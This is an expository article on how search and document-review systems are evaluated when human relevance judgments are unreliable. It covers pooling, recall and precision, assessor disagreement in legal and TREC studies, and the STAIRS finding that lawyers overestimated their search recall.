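# Evaluating AI when human relevance judgments are unreliable: what can serve as ground truth

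## Relevance judgments and how they become an answer key

Information retrieval is the study of how to find documents that meet a person's need for information. The field produced web search engines, the software lawyers use to find evidence in a company's email, and the tools medical researchers use to screen thousands of published studies for the few that bear on a treatment. To learn how well such a system works, researchers compare its output with relevance judgments of the same documents. A relevance judgment is a decision that a document does or does not meet a stated information need. The assessor who makes it is usually a person but can be a language model. The answer key is the set of judgments that researchers treat as correct when they score a system.

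If an assessor overlooks a relevant document and a search system finds it, the scoring program counts an error against the system because its output doesn't match the answer key. Soboroff (2024) states in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* that a system that beats the human assessor must score less than perfectly, so the answer key sets an upper limit on the performance anyone can measure.

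Such cases do occur. Mäntylä, Matsubara and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening*, compared language models with human screeners on six literature reviews in software engineering. They used the human decisions as the reference and counted every model disagreement as a false negative or a false positive. They then examined the roughly one hundred disagreements and attributed five to human error. In at least one of the five, a model had included a paper that the human screening had left out, and the tally still counted this as a false positive.

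Five in a hundred is not many, and *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) gives a further reason for caution. It compared nine screening outputs, some from people and some from language models, on 316 records that had proved eligible. Seven of these records were caught by only one output each, and in every case it was a human one. However, the comparison leaves out any eligible records that none of the study's four original workflows passed on for a final check.

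### Who makes the judgments

*Effects of Inconsistent Relevance Judgments on Information Retrieval Test Results* (Saracevic, 2008) sorts the people who supply judgments for search tests into four groups: the person who asked the question, a specialist who stands in for that person, an information professional who may not know the topic well, and bystanders such as students. The people who asked the questions are the hardest to recruit, so researchers use them least. Saracevic also complained that many reports barely explain how their documents were judged relevant.

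The best-known search tests come from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US standards institute NIST has run since the early 1990s. A typical TREC task takes six contractors two to four weeks, according to Soboroff. TREC's *Data* (2000) defines a document as relevant if the assessor would use information from it when writing a report on the subject. One useful passage is enough, even if it is a small part of the document. Because the assessor never writes the report, Soboroff calls the judgment a prediction, much like the search system's. Some newer collections replace the yes-or-no decision with grades. In two recent TREC tasks that drew on a collection of 138 million passages, NIST's assessors used a scale from 0 to 3, according to *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (2025).

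In a lawsuit or an investigation, the information need typically comes from the opponent, who sends a request for production describing the documents it wants. Lawyers call a document that meets the request "responsive". Grossman and Cormack (2018), in *Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery*, describe what usually follows. The producing side narrows the collection by custodian, date or search term, and reviewers read what is left. Even then, irrelevant documents often outnumber relevant ones ten to one. A more authoritative reviewer may re-check a portion, but the first reviewer's decision is final for the great majority of documents, which are read only once.

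Medical reviewers take more precautions. In a systematic review, they gather the research on a question by a fixed procedure. They search databases, screen titles and abstracts, and then read the remaining papers in full against written eligibility criteria. Cochrane, which publishes such reviews, requires at least two people to decide on eligibility independently and to fix in advance how they will resolve disagreements. It calls a second screener desirable but not mandatory for the first pass through titles and abstracts. JBI's *4.2.6 Selection of studies*, from another review manual, is stricter and has two or more reviewers work independently at both stages, settling disputes by consensus or with a third reviewer. These decisions later serve as an answer key for software. For example, *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials*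 scored three language models against the human reviewers' classifications in five reviews.

### Building a test collection

A test collection consists of documents, written information needs, and relevance judgments that link the two. The usual way of building one goes back to experiments that Cyril Cleverdon led at the College of Aeronautics in Cranfield, England, in the 1950s and 1960s. Sanderson (2010), in *Test Collection Based Evaluation of Information Retrieval Systems*, describes how Cleverdon built the second and more influential Cranfield collection. He drew 1,400 documents (titles, author names and abstracts) from the reference lists of about 200 recent papers. He asked each paper's author to write a question that summed up the problem the paper addressed, and to rate each of its references from 1 to 5 for relevance to that question. Students then checked every document against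 every question, and the authors judged any further documents the students thought might be relevant. The finished collection had 221 questions and a judgment for every document on every question, or about 309,000 judgments.

Soboroff lists several simplifying assumptions in the Cranfield design. The documents and the information needs stay fixed, relevance means being on the topic, the relevance of one document does not depend on which others the user has already read, and one set of judgments represents all users. The design also assumes that somebody has judged every document, and this assumption is the first to fail as collections grow. At two judgments a minute, one assessor working eight hours every day would need nearly four centuries to judge 138 million passages for a single question.

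In 1975, Karen Spärck Jones and Keith van Rijsbergen proposed a way round this that they named pooling, in which assessors read only the documents that a range of different searches has turned up. TREC used pooling on a large scale, and Sanderson describes the procedure of its first eight years. The organisers gathered documents, mainly news articles and US government papers, and members of the assessment team then wrote about 50 topics a year. A topic states an information need more fully than a search query does, with a short title, a one-sentence description and a narrative that sets out what counts as relevant. UMBC's lecture slides, *Test Collections*, reproduce a topic on petroleum exploration near the Falkland Islands whose narrative rules out documents about exploration in continental South America. The team tried out candidate topics on the collection and dropped those with too many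 or too few relevant documents.

Next, research groups ran the topics through their own systems and returned up to 1,000 ranked documents for each. The organisers merged the top 100 from each list (in later years the top 50) into a pool, keeping one copy of each document. They sorted the pool by document number so that rank could not influence the assessor. The assessor, wherever possible the person who had written the topic, read the whole pool and marked each document relevant or not relevant. Pools averaged 1,464 documents per topic, and a year's judging took about 75 working days.

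Assessors read only the documents in the pool, and TREC tells users of its collections that all other documents are counted as irrelevant in scoring. A system can therefore lose marks for finding a relevant document, either because an assessor misjudged it or because no assessor read it.

Pooling misses some relevant documents. To find out how many, Donna Harman, who led TREC in its early years, had assessors judge documents at ranks 101 to 200. As Sanderson reports, they found 11% more relevant documents in a sample from the second TREC and 21% more in the third, which Harman thought acceptable. Justin Zobel estimated that pools 500 deep would have doubled the number of extra relevant documents, so he tested whether the gaps put some systems at an unfair disadvantage. For each system, he removed from the answer key the relevant documents that only that system had contributed and rescored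 all the systems, and found that their order changed little.

Sanderson knew of only one set of results that would have scored badly if it had not contributed to the pool. It contained many relevant documents that used none of the words in the topic's title, while most of the relevant documents in the answer key used at least one. Sanderson concedes that few researchers look for such cases, so the lack of known examples is weak evidence that they are rare. Even one case matters, because an incomplete answer key is least accurate for systems that find relevant documents other systems miss.

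Pooling is still the usual method, according to *Measuring Hypothesis Testing Errors in the Evaluation of Retrieval Systems* (2025), though large collections strain it. The *Overview of the TREC 2022 deep learning track* (2025) reports that in one 2021 TREC task, the judging budget ran out before assessors had found a reasonably complete set of relevant documents. Slides from CLEF (2020), a European counterpart of TREC, describe a newer method for the same series of tasks. Assessors start with only the top ten documents from each system, and a learning program then suggests the unjudged document most likely to be relevant as the next one to read.

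### Recall, precision and agreement

We can define the measures with an invented example in which two assessors, A and B, each judge the same 1,000 documents for the same information need.

| | B: relevant | B: not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: relevant | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| A: not relevant | 8 | 972 | 980 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

If A's judgments are the answer key, prevalence (the share of the collection that is relevant, which lawyers call "richness") is 20 in 1,000, or 2%. A search system returns 25 documents, 15 of which A marked relevant. Its recall, the share of all relevant documents that it found, is 15 out of 20, or 75%. Its precision, the share of the returned documents that are relevant, is 15 out of 25, or 60%. Researchers report the two together because either is easy to raise alone. A system that returned all 1,000 documents would have perfect recall but a precision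 of 2%. Recall is also harder to measure, because its denominator includes any relevant documents that nobody has found.

Prevalence is usually low, and in the five medical reviews above it ranged from 0.5% (20 eligible studies among 3,966) to 14%. Low prevalence reduces precision even when a system recognises relevant documents just as well, because there are more irrelevant documents it can wrongly mark as relevant. In *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles*, language models from 2024 and earlier reached a precision of up to 0.927 on a balanced set of 800 records. On 119,695 records from realistic searches, the best combinations of model and prompt reached a precision of only 0.004 to 0.096, while the share of eligible studies they found stayed high.

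Low prevalence also distorts comparisons between assessors. A and B agreed on 984 documents (98.4%), but both rejected 972 of them, most of which were presumably easy. An assessor who marked every document not relevant without reading any would agree with A 98% of the time. Overlap excludes joint rejections. It is the number of documents that both assessors call relevant, divided by the number that at least one calls relevant. Here it is 12 out of 28, or 43%.

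Cohen's kappa takes another route and subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

P(A) is the observed agreement, and P(E) is the agreement expected if each assessor kept their number of "relevant" marks but assigned them at random. Both assessors use that mark 2% of the time, so P(E) is 0.02² + 0.98² = 0.961, and kappa is 0.59. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, so the assessor who read nothing would get 0.

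*Assessing relevance*, a Stanford NLP textbook chapter, gives an example in which two judges agree on 370 of 400 documents, or 92.5%. They call most of the documents relevant, chance agreement is lower than for A and B, and kappa is 0.776. The chapter's rule of thumb is that a kappa above 0.8 is good, one from 0.67 to 0.8 is fair, and anything lower is a dubious basis for an evaluation. A and B's kappa is in the dubious range, even though they agree on 98.4% of documents.

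### Technology-assisted review

In technology-assisted review, software learns from human judgments which documents to show or select. It is commonly used in legal work and medical reviews, according to *Normalised Precision at Fixed Recall for Evaluating TAR* (Kusa, Peikos et al., 2024). Grossman and Cormack, who developed and advocate one form of it, describe the workflow as follows. The reviewer starts with a few relevant documents, usually best found with a simple search because a random sample may contain none. In simple passive learning, the reviewer chooses the training examples, while in simple active learning, the software chooses the documents it is least sure of for the reviewer to code. With either method, reviewers typically use a control set, a random sample they code separately, to help decide when to end training. The software then labels the whole collection, and people generally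 re-read the documents it labelled relevant. Continuous active learning has no separate training phase. The software keeps suggesting the documents it rates most likely to be relevant, and learns from each of the reviewer's decisions, until relevant documents run out. One simple rule is to stop the review once "not relevant" decisions outnumber "relevant" ones by 1,000.

### How good a system is, and which system is better

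Test collections exist to show researchers which of two ranking methods is better. A lawyer who has to defend a finished review needs an absolute measure of how much of the relevant material it found. In *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, a set of NIST slides, Voorhees calls the absolute score "not meaningful" because it changes with the assessor and because people themselves cannot reach 100% on both recall and precision.

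Suppose the invented example includes a second system. By A's judgments, the first system finds 15 of the 20 relevant documents and the second finds 12. By B's judgments, the first finds 12 of 20 and the second finds 9. The first system's recall drops from 75% to 60% although its output is the same, but it leads under both assessors. Some other numbers would have reversed the order, so experiments are needed to find out whether real rankings stay the same when the assessor changes.

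Lawyers cannot rely on comparisons so easily, because a court may have to decide whether one particular review was good enough. Grossman and Cormack warn that a claim of "70% recall" means almost nothing unless the reader knows who made the reference judgments and how. If an independent reviewer made them, the figure is the percentage of documents that reviewer judged relevant that the review also found. Some of the reviewer's judgments will be wrong or disputable. The figure also depends on which part of the work it covers. Many estimates cover only the documents left after keyword culling, so relevant documents removed by the culling do not count as missed.

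## How much expert reviewers disagree

A recall figure depends on who made the reference judgments, which matters because qualified people often disagree. Researchers found this out in the first recorded test of retrieval systems, in the early 1950s. As Saracevic recounts, two organisations with competing indexing methods each searched the same 15,000 documents for 98 requests and then judged the results. One called 2,200 documents relevant and the other 1,998, but the two lists had little in common. After the groups went through each other's choices and accepted some of them, they still agreed on only 30.9%, and the test went no further. According to Saracevic, later researchers concluded that they should never use more than one judge per question.

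Saracevic also reviewed the consistency studies of the next fifty years. Overlap tended to be around 30% between different groups of people. It reached 80% or more among experts in laboratory conditions, and fell each time a study added another judge. Saracevic warns that these generalisations are closer to hypotheses because the studies used such different methods.

### A merger investigation, reviewed three times

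The best-known figures for lawyers come from the US Justice Department's antitrust review of Verizon's acquisition of MCI. The department requested documents, and 225 attorneys reviewed 1.6 million items in about four months, working 16 hours a day, seven days a week, at a cost of $13.6 million. About two years later, Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot gave a random sample of 5,000 of these documents to two new teams of five reviewers, as reported in *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery* (2010). Both teams worked for a firm that specialises in legal review and had experience of the subject matter. Neither knew how the original attorneys had coded the documents.

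| Comparison | Both say responsive | Only the first | Only the second | Neither | Agreement | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original and Team A | 238 | 250 | 971 | 3,541 | 75.6% | 0.163 |
| Original and Team B | 263 | 225 | 1,175 | 3,337 | 72.0% | 0.158 |
| Team A and Team B | 580 | 629 | 858 | 2,933 | 70.3% | 0.281 |

The low overlap with the original review is partly because the original attorneys were stricter. They marked 9.8% of the sample responsive, while Team A marked 24.2% and Team B 28.8%. Team A's list was so much longer that the overlap could not have exceeded 0.40 even if it had included all 488 documents on the original list. But Team A included only 238 of the 488, a little under half. A random list as long as Team A's would have included about 118. Strictness explains even less of the disagreement between Teams A and B, which marked similar numbers of documents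 and worked for the same firm but had an overlap of only 0.28.

Where the new teams disagreed with the original review, the original review was not necessarily right. Roitblat and colleagues point out that few if any of its 225 attorneys knew much about the business issues or the case strategy when they started, and that the long hours almost certainly tired them. They call the result "a realistic if not particularly reliable standard". The researchers also had an interest in the outcome. Oot was a Verizon litigator, Roitblat worked for a company in the document-review business, and the study set out to show that software could replace manual review, which is easier to argue if human reviewers agree poorly with each other.

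### Disagreement among TREC assessors

Overlap is also low among reviewers who are not attorneys. For the fourth TREC, the assessor who wrote each topic judged the whole pool, and two other TREC assessors later re-judged part of it. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, describe these assessors as retired analysts. Webber, Chandar and Carterette (2012), in *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth*, estimated that the two later assessors' overlaps with the topic's author were 0.295 and 0.350.

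Voorhees had earlier reported 0.42 and 0.49 from the same judgments, and the difference comes from sampling. The second assessors read at most 200 documents that the author had called relevant and 200 that the author had called irrelevant. On average, this covered 91% of the relevant documents but only 14% of the irrelevant ones, which were far more numerous. A second assessor would have found some relevant documents among the unread 86%, and each would have lowered the overlap. The lower figures are estimates for the whole pool, scaled up from the sample, and better indicate what would happen if somebody else had built the answer key.

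Webber, Chandar and Carterette then examined which documents the assessors disagreed about. They gave each document a higher score the higher the competing systems had ranked it. When the author had called a document relevant, the second assessor almost always agreed if its score was high, but disagreed about half the time if its score was low. The author had called a few high-scoring documents irrelevant, and the second assessor was very likely to disagree with those judgments. An answer key therefore seems least reliable where many systems contradict it. The pattern was strong on average, but its strength varied greatly by topic.

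TREC's legal exercises produced similar results with different assessors, mostly law students. Roitblat and colleagues report that the 2008 assessors re-judged a small sample from earlier years, ten relevant and ten irrelevant documents per topic. They confirmed only 58% of the documents that earlier assessors had called relevant, and called 18% of the supposedly irrelevant ones relevant. Cormack and Grossman cite overlaps of 0.158 to 0.350 between professional reviewers. For a 2026 review of opioid-industry documents, they calculate an overlap of 0.32 between contract lawyers and an expert. Even an archivist who re-judged his own earlier decisions reached only 0.60 to 0.81.

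### Briefed barristers in an Irish lawsuit

*Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project* (Harbison, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) reports on a group of well-paid, closely supervised specialists, all barristers with experience of large document reviews. The administrators of a defunct Irish insurance company were suing its former auditors for about $1 billion, and the auditors demanded documents under 74 criteria from a collection of more than 300 million. Because the results had to be defensible in court, the administrators' side spent about €3 million on testing review methods in 2021 and 2022. They merged the 70 criteria that needed a relevance decision into ten broader categories.

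The barristers worked in pairs or in groups of four. Both members of a pair received the same briefing from the same people at the same time. They read separate batches of documents, but each also read 10% of the partner's documents, so the organisers could compare two decisions on each shared document.

Agreement on these shared documents ranged from 56% to 97% over twelve reviews. It was above 80% in eight reviews, and 74%, 69%, 66% and 56% in the other four. These percentages include documents that both barristers rejected, so they are comparable with the 70% to 76% in the merger investigation but not with the overlaps. The 56% is odd because another pair had already reviewed the same category and reached 89%, and the later pair had conferred about what should count as relevant. Since the earlier pair mostly agreed, a badly worded category can't be the whole explanation, although the mix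 of documents may have differed.

In five of the reviews, solicitors from the law firm on the case, who knew the issues very well, also judged the shared documents as a quality check. Averaged over the five reviews, the paired barristers agreed with each other on 81.6% of documents, and the solicitors agreed with the barristers at the same rate. If the solicitors had always been right and the barristers had made independent mistakes, two barristers who were each right 82% of the time would have agreed with each other on only about 70% of documents. They agreed more often than that, so either the solicitors also made mistakes or the barristers shared an interpretation that the solicitors did not. Harbison and colleagues doubt that such a check adds much where reviewers already work in pairs.

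Individual barristers' relevance judgments also drifted away from those of their colleagues. In one review, four barristers worked at about the same speed using continuous active learning, so the share of relevant documents should have fallen for all of them as the review neared its end. The table gives the percentage of documents that each barrister marked relevant in selected batches.

| Batch | A | L | D | J |
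|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 92% | 82% | 92% | 100% |
| 31 | 14% | 46% | 69% | 99% |
| 35 | 3% | 25% | 59% | 100% |
| 39 | finished | 3% | 15% | 97% |
| 42 | | finished | 3% | 87% |
| 47 | | | finished | 86% |
| 52 | | | | 10% |

Reviewer J had developed a much broader idea of relevance than the other three and kept finding "relevant" documents long after they had stopped, so one person's reading of the request can also determine how long such a review lasts. The same thing happened in other reviews, with other barristers, categories and software. Harbison and colleagues say these reviewers had formed their own view of the criterion from documents they had already read, or had learned, usually wrongly, to associate certain words with relevance. The correct criterion was in their briefing notes throughout. The shared documents revealed this drift quickly but did not prevent it.

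To test their assumption that most disagreements would be about borderline documents, the organisers asked pairs of barristers to grade about 2,400 documents in each of three categories as "strongly agree", "agree", "unsure" or "not relevant". The pairs chose the same grade for 66%, 81% and 69% of documents in the three categories. They differed on 2,006 documents. On 1,073 of these, their grades were two or three steps apart, including 241 that one barrister graded "strongly agree" and the other "not relevant".

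The scale makes the gaps look somewhat wider than they are. In 762 of the 1,073 cases, one barrister chose "agree" and the other "not relevant", which are two grades apart only because "unsure" lies between them. Many people would call that an ordinary yes-or-no disagreement. But neither barrister chose "unsure" in these cases, which is evidence against the assumption that people disagree mainly where they are in doubt.

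### Careless error or a different idea of relevance

Reviewers can disagree because one of them made a careless mistake or because they understand the request differently. Anyone building an answer key needs to know which is more common, since reviewers can fix careless mistakes by rereading carefully, but that won't settle what the request means.

Grossman and Cormack (2012) argued in *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review* that low agreement between reviewers does not prove that responsiveness is a matter of opinion. Some commentators had taken it as proof that no correct answer exists. Grossman and Cormack showed eleven volunteers, most of them well-known lawyers or judges in the field, 25 drawings of the letter T and asked them to judge, without a ruler, which were taller than they were wide. The volunteers gave nine different answers, and some pairs agreed on as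 few as 12% of the letters. But every T's height differed from its width by at least 5%, so each had a correct answer, and the volunteers' accuracy ranged from 48% to 96%. Grossman and Cormack acknowledge that the game has nothing to do with documents, and it shows only that people can agree poorly even when a correct answer exists.

Their main evidence came from the 2009 TREC legal exercise, which had seven mock requests for documents. For each request, a senior lawyer called the Topic Authority wrote guidelines on what counted as responsive. Law students and contract attorneys then judged about 49,000 documents. The teams whose systems were being tested could appeal these decisions to the Topic Authority. They appealed 2,976 decisions and won 2,652 of the appeals (89%).

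Grossman and Cormack took up to 50 of the overturned decisions from each group (by request and by the first reviewer's answer) and asked whether a reasonable person could have defended either answer. For a request about the destruction of documents, an email that mentioned shredding documents was clearly responsive, and one that used "rip it to shreds" as a figure of speech clearly was not. A message about deleting spare copies of a list was arguable. They thought the Topic Authority was clearly right in nearly 90% of cases and clearly wrong in about 5%, and they considered about 5% arguable. They had expected the opposite result, but concluded that the vast majority of the disagreements were simple human error.

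Webber, Chandar and Carterette objected that the sample was biased because the teams appealed only decisions they thought were plainly wrong. Grossman and Cormack had argued that the teams had every incentive to appeal whenever they disagreed, and so presumably accepted the decisions they did not appeal. That seems too strong, because a team gains little from an appeal it expects to lose, and nothing from correcting a mistake that helps its own score. Grossman and Cormack also left out the 324 appeals that the Topic Authority rejected, which probably included more arguable documents. They estimated that about 0.45% of all the judged documents were arguable, but they assumed that there were few such documents outside their sample.

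The result also depends on who decides what is "clear". Grossman had been the Topic Authority for one of the seven requests, and she and Cormack admit that they were not at arm's length from the exercise. Cormack had disputed ten of her decisions or called them arguable, so she judged those documents again without seeing her earlier answers. She confirmed five decisions, reversed three and called two documents arguable. These were the hardest cases in the sample, so they don't measure her usual error rate, but they show that the final authority's judgment was not completely stable either.

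Other researchers attribute more of the disagreement to differences of opinion. In *On Design and Evaluation of High-Recall Retrieval Systems for Electronic Discovery*, Roegiest (2017) studied what happens when stand-in assessors train the software instead of the authority, the person whose judgment defines relevance. He found that the stand-ins did worse because their opinions differed from the authority's, not because they were less able to recognise relevant documents. In some cases, techniques that broadened a stand-in's idea of relevance made the results as good as the authority's. Roitblat and colleagues had allowed for both causes, with tiredness and distraction producing random errors, and differences in how reviewers interpret the request or what they are trying to achieve producing systematic ones.

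Grossman and Cormack now sound less confident that a correct answer exists. They co-wrote the Irish study, which concludes that a "gold standard" of relevance is unlikely. In their 2026 paper, they write that disagreement between two reviews does not make either unreasonable.

The 2009 evidence shows that first-pass reviewers make many plain mistakes. The Topic Authorities overturned 29% of the decisions that a document was responsive. But this evidence doesn't establish that honest differences of opinion are rare, especially where nobody has written detailed guidelines. Reviewer J applied the wrong criterion quite consistently for twenty batches, which is hard to classify as either a plain mistake or a difference of opinion. Webber, Chandar and Carterette distinguish inattention, different conceptions of relevance, and different thresholds for the same conception. They wrote that nobody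 knew how much disagreement each of these caused, and the Irish data can't separate them either.

### What changes a reviewer's judgment

Subject knowledge seems to increase agreement in some fields. Saracevic describes a 1967 experiment in which groups of medical experts agreed 56% to 58% of the time on documents about diabetes, compared with 40% to 44% for medical librarians. The evidence that legal training increases agreement is weaker. In *Variations in Assessor Agreement in Due Diligence* (Roegiest and McNulty, 2019), nine lawyers searched 50 contracts for passages on five topics that might pose a risk in a business deal. Lawyers with more experience of such work did not differ strongly from those with less. The nine agreed fairly well on where the relevant passages were, better than assessors in other studies, but less well on where each passage began and ended.

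How much reviewers disagree also depends on the request. Irish court rules require a party to produce documents "relating to any matter in question", which is a very broad criterion. In the 2009 TREC exercise, the Topic Authority overturned 60% of the "responsive" decisions on a request about a type of commodity transaction, but only 2.5% on a request about football. Newer search tests may make the problem worse. *Variations in Relevance Judgments* (2025) points out that their information needs often have no description or narrative, which leaves more room for different interpretations. *Relevance Judgment Convergence Degree* (Zhu, Nimmagadda and colleagues, 2022) proposes measuring how closely assessors agree on each query and using the result to decide which queries belong in a test.

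Lawyers also have reasons to read the same request broadly or narrowly. The Topic Authorities of the 2008 TREC exercise, whom Roitblat and colleagues quote, said that where a lawyer draws the line on relevance depends on the opponent, the risk in handing a document over, and the client's willingness to face a challenge for producing too little. A lawyer may draw the line differently at different times in the same case. A later assessor who sees only the request and the document cannot reconstruct that decision.

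Reviewers may also be influenced by the other documents they see. OrcaTec (2011), Roitblat's company, explained this with signal detection theory, which describes how people decide whether a faint tone is present. The decision depends on the evidence, the listener's sensitivity to it, how often tones occur, and the consequences of each kind of mistake. By this reasoning, a reviewer who expects most documents to be responsive should need less evidence to call one responsive. Harbison and colleagues noticed something like this in Ireland, where barristers who received batches with a lot of relevant material seemed more willing to accept doubtful documents. They also thought the commercial software confused reviewers by mixing in low-ranked documents.

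Roegiest found the opposite in a user study. People were significantly less likely to mark a document relevant if the software had selected it as probably relevant than if the software had selected it at random or because its relevance was uncertain. Perhaps a doubtful document looks worse next to several good ones. Roegiest compared the methods directly, whereas the Irish observations were a by-product of other work, and two of the Irish authors had developed the software that competed with the commercial product. Roegiest's result is therefore more trustworthy, but there isn't enough evidence to predict which effect a given review will show.

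More detailed instructions may not make assessors agree more. *Do detailed instructions improve assessor agreement?* (Webber, 2012) tested this with two final-year high school students and the TREC request about the destruction of documents. The students judged one set of about 234 documents with only the one-sentence request, and another set with the Topic Authority's five pages of criteria and examples. Cohen's kappa between them was 0.519 with the short version and 0.528 with the long one. With the long version, agreement with the official judgments rose from 0.454 to 0.555 for one student and fell from 0.710 to 0.637 for the other. None of these changes was statistically significant. Webber suggests that people may be unable to put their idea of relevance into writing, or that readers can't keep so many rules in mind. However, the test covered only one request and two assessors, and Webber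 had planned the sample size to detect only a large improvement, of about 0.23 in kappa.

The students agreed with the official judgments at least as well as the professionals did. On the long instructions, their kappas were 0.555 and 0.637, compared with 0.320 for the legally trained reviewers in the original exercise. The comparison is rough because Webber had chosen the students' documents so that half were relevant, and kappa depends on the proportion of relevant documents.

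Working together has a larger effect on agreement. In an experiment by Eero Sormunen, also described in Webber's slides, master's students re-judged 2,772 TREC documents over six months, with a trial set, corrections and regular meetings. Their agreement corresponds to an overlap of about 0.7, twice the usual figure for professionals. When Webber's two students later went through their documents again together, their kappa with each other rose to 0.95 or more. One student also moved significantly closer to the official judgments, while the other, who had started closer, hardly changed. Webber thinks the first student may simply have adopted the second's view.

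## Why reviewers believe they have found more than they have

People can only disagree about documents they have read, but every search also leaves some relevant documents unread, and searchers tend to underestimate how many. The best-known evidence comes from *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985), which tested STAIRS, an IBM program for searching the full text of a collection for words and combinations of words.

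### The STAIRS study

The collection held just under 40,000 documents, or about 350,000 pages, which a company had loaded into STAIRS to defend itself in a lawsuit. *STAIRS Redux* (Blair, 1996) reports that the suit concerned the construction of the Bay Area Rapid Transit system and that $237 million was at stake. The parties had just settled when the test took place, but the participants were the people who had worked on the case.

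The two principal defence lawyers wrote 51 requests for information. Two paralegals who knew both the case and the software turned the requests into queries and gave paper copies of the results to the lawyer who had asked. The lawyer rated each document "vital", "satisfactory", "marginally relevant" or "irrelevant" and could ask for more searching as often as necessary. Every request went through several revisions. A search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that the results were satisfactory, meaning that the lawyer believed they included more than 75% of the relevant documents. The lawyers had chosen this figure as the minimum they needed for the defence.

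To measure recall, Blair and Maron had to find relevant documents that the lawyers had missed. A typical request had only 100 to 200 relevant documents in the collection, too few for a random sample of manageable size to pick up. So they sampled from groups of documents that resembled the ones the lawyers had found. If a lawyer had been satisfied with a query that required the terms A, B, C and D, one group was the documents that contained A, B and C but not D, another was those with A, B and D but not C, and so on. A query with n terms gives 2ⁿ − 2 such groups, or 14 for four terms. The groups don't overlap or contain anything the query had already retrieved. The researchers also added synonyms for the lawyers' terms. They then sent random samples from these groups to the lawyer who had made the request, without saying that the search had missed these documents.

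Blair and Maron calculated results for 40 requests and used the other 11 to check their methods. Precision averaged 79%, but recall averaged only 20% and ranged from 2.8% to 78.7%. Only one of the 40 searches reached 75% recall, though the lawyers believed every search had exceeded it. Sampling error aside, the 20% average is an upper limit, because relevant documents outside the sampled groups did not count as missed. Blair and Maron thought they might have found fewer than half of the relevant documents that the searches missed.

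Disagreement between assessors can't explain the result, since the same lawyer judged both the retrieved and the missed documents. The researchers also had the lawyers re-judge some sets weeks later. A few documents dropped from "vital" to a lower grade, but none changed between relevant and irrelevant. The lawyers were much more consistent than the archivist who re-judged his own decisions, perhaps because they were judging whether a document would be useful in a case they knew well.

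### Why the lawyers thought they had finished

The missed documents used words the searchers had not thought of. One request concerned an accident, and the queries combined the word "accident" with several names. People who had been involved, and who were perhaps to blame, tended to write "unfortunate situation" or "difficulty", while their critics wrote "accident". The minutes of one meeting began with a remark that everyone knew why they were there. A search for "accident" was therefore likely to miss some of the documents a lawyer would most want to see.

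For another request, about "trap correction", the researchers found documents that called the same thing "wire warp" or the "shunt correction system". Its inventor called it the "Roman circle method", and it was known as the "air truck" in a city where engineers had tested it. The researchers spent more than 40 hours searching for these alternative names and stopped only because they ran out of time. For a request that the paralegals had searched with three key terms, the researchers found 26 more terms that led to relevant documents.

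Searchers also lost documents by narrowing their queries. A single common word could return more than 10,000 documents, so they added required words until the list was short enough to read. Blair and Maron illustrate the effect with invented probabilities. Suppose a searcher has a 60% chance of thinking of one word, which appears in 70% of the relevant documents, and a 50% chance of thinking of another, which appears in 60%. If these probabilities are independent, the chance that a query requiring both words retrieves a given relevant document is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6, or about 13%. For five words, with every probability at 0.7, it is less than 3%. This calculation overstates the problem for a complete search, because people combine the results of many queries, but the lawyers' queries often required four or five terms.

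The lawyers could not see these losses. On average, about four in five of the documents they received were relevant, so the system appeared to be working well. Blair uses the information scientist Don Swanson's 1960 term, the "fallacy of abundance", for the belief that little can remain hidden when a search has found so much. Blair and Maron tested whether the lawyers were mistaking high precision for high recall. Precision averaged 85.4% when a lawyer had accepted the first set of results, compared with 79% for all requests. The difference was not statistically significant, so their data don't confirm this plausible explanation.

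Knowing the documents did not stop the lawyers from overestimating how much they had found either. They and the paralegals had spent a year choosing the collection from a larger set, so they had seen every document in it at least once. Sometimes they said they remembered more relevant documents than a search had returned, and they searched further, but they still ended up convinced that they had found at least 75%. Blair attributes this to people remembering the gist of a document but not its exact words, which a word search needs. When the lawyers repeated five of the searches at the terminal themselves, their recall averaged 15.2%, compared with 10.7% for the paralegals, a difference that was not significant.

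Other searchers have been just as overconfident. Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, cite a 2009 experiment by Maureen Dostert and Diane Kelly in which most participants thought they had found 51% to 60% of the relevant documents. Their average recall was 7%. Grossman and Cormack also report that keyword searches in TREC's legal exercises had an average recall of 57% in 2006, 22% in 2007 and 24% in 2008. They consider these figures consistent with the 20% recall in the STAIRS study, but the 2006 figure is nearly three times as high, so keyword searches do not always have recall near 20%.

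### What Blair defended and conceded

IBM had said its own studies showed recall of 80% to 90% for STAIRS, and many readers suspected that the test had been unusual in some way. In 1996, Blair replied that the conditions had been unusually good. The searchers had selected the documents themselves, and IBM thought highly enough of these searchers to have them demonstrate STAIRS to potential customers. They did no better in the second half of the test than in the first, which suggests that inexperience wasn't holding them back. Blair therefore regarded the test's 20% recall as a best case. Earlier, more favourable tests of full-text searching had used collections of fewer than 760 documents, where a searcher has much less need to narrow a query.

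Another objection was that the searchers rather than the software had failed, because some combination of words would have retrieved almost any document. Blair and Maron compared this argument to selling someone a combination lock and telling them finding the combination is their problem. Either way, the lawyers' estimate of their own recall was wrong.

Blair later softened the study's attack on full-text searching. Typing in and checking each document had cost $26 in the late 1970s, or more than $1 million for the collection. By 1996, most documents were electronic from the start, and he accepted that a simple word search was arguably better than nothing. He expected higher recall for newspaper articles, which reliably give names and dates. He also acknowledged that he had never compared STAIRS with a manually indexed system. He conceded that true recall may be impossible to measure in a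 large collection, and that his method gives only a reasonable maximum.

Blair also pointed out that evaluators who make little effort to find missed documents will report high recall. They have little reason to try harder, because everyone involved wants to hear that recall is high.

### The elusion test

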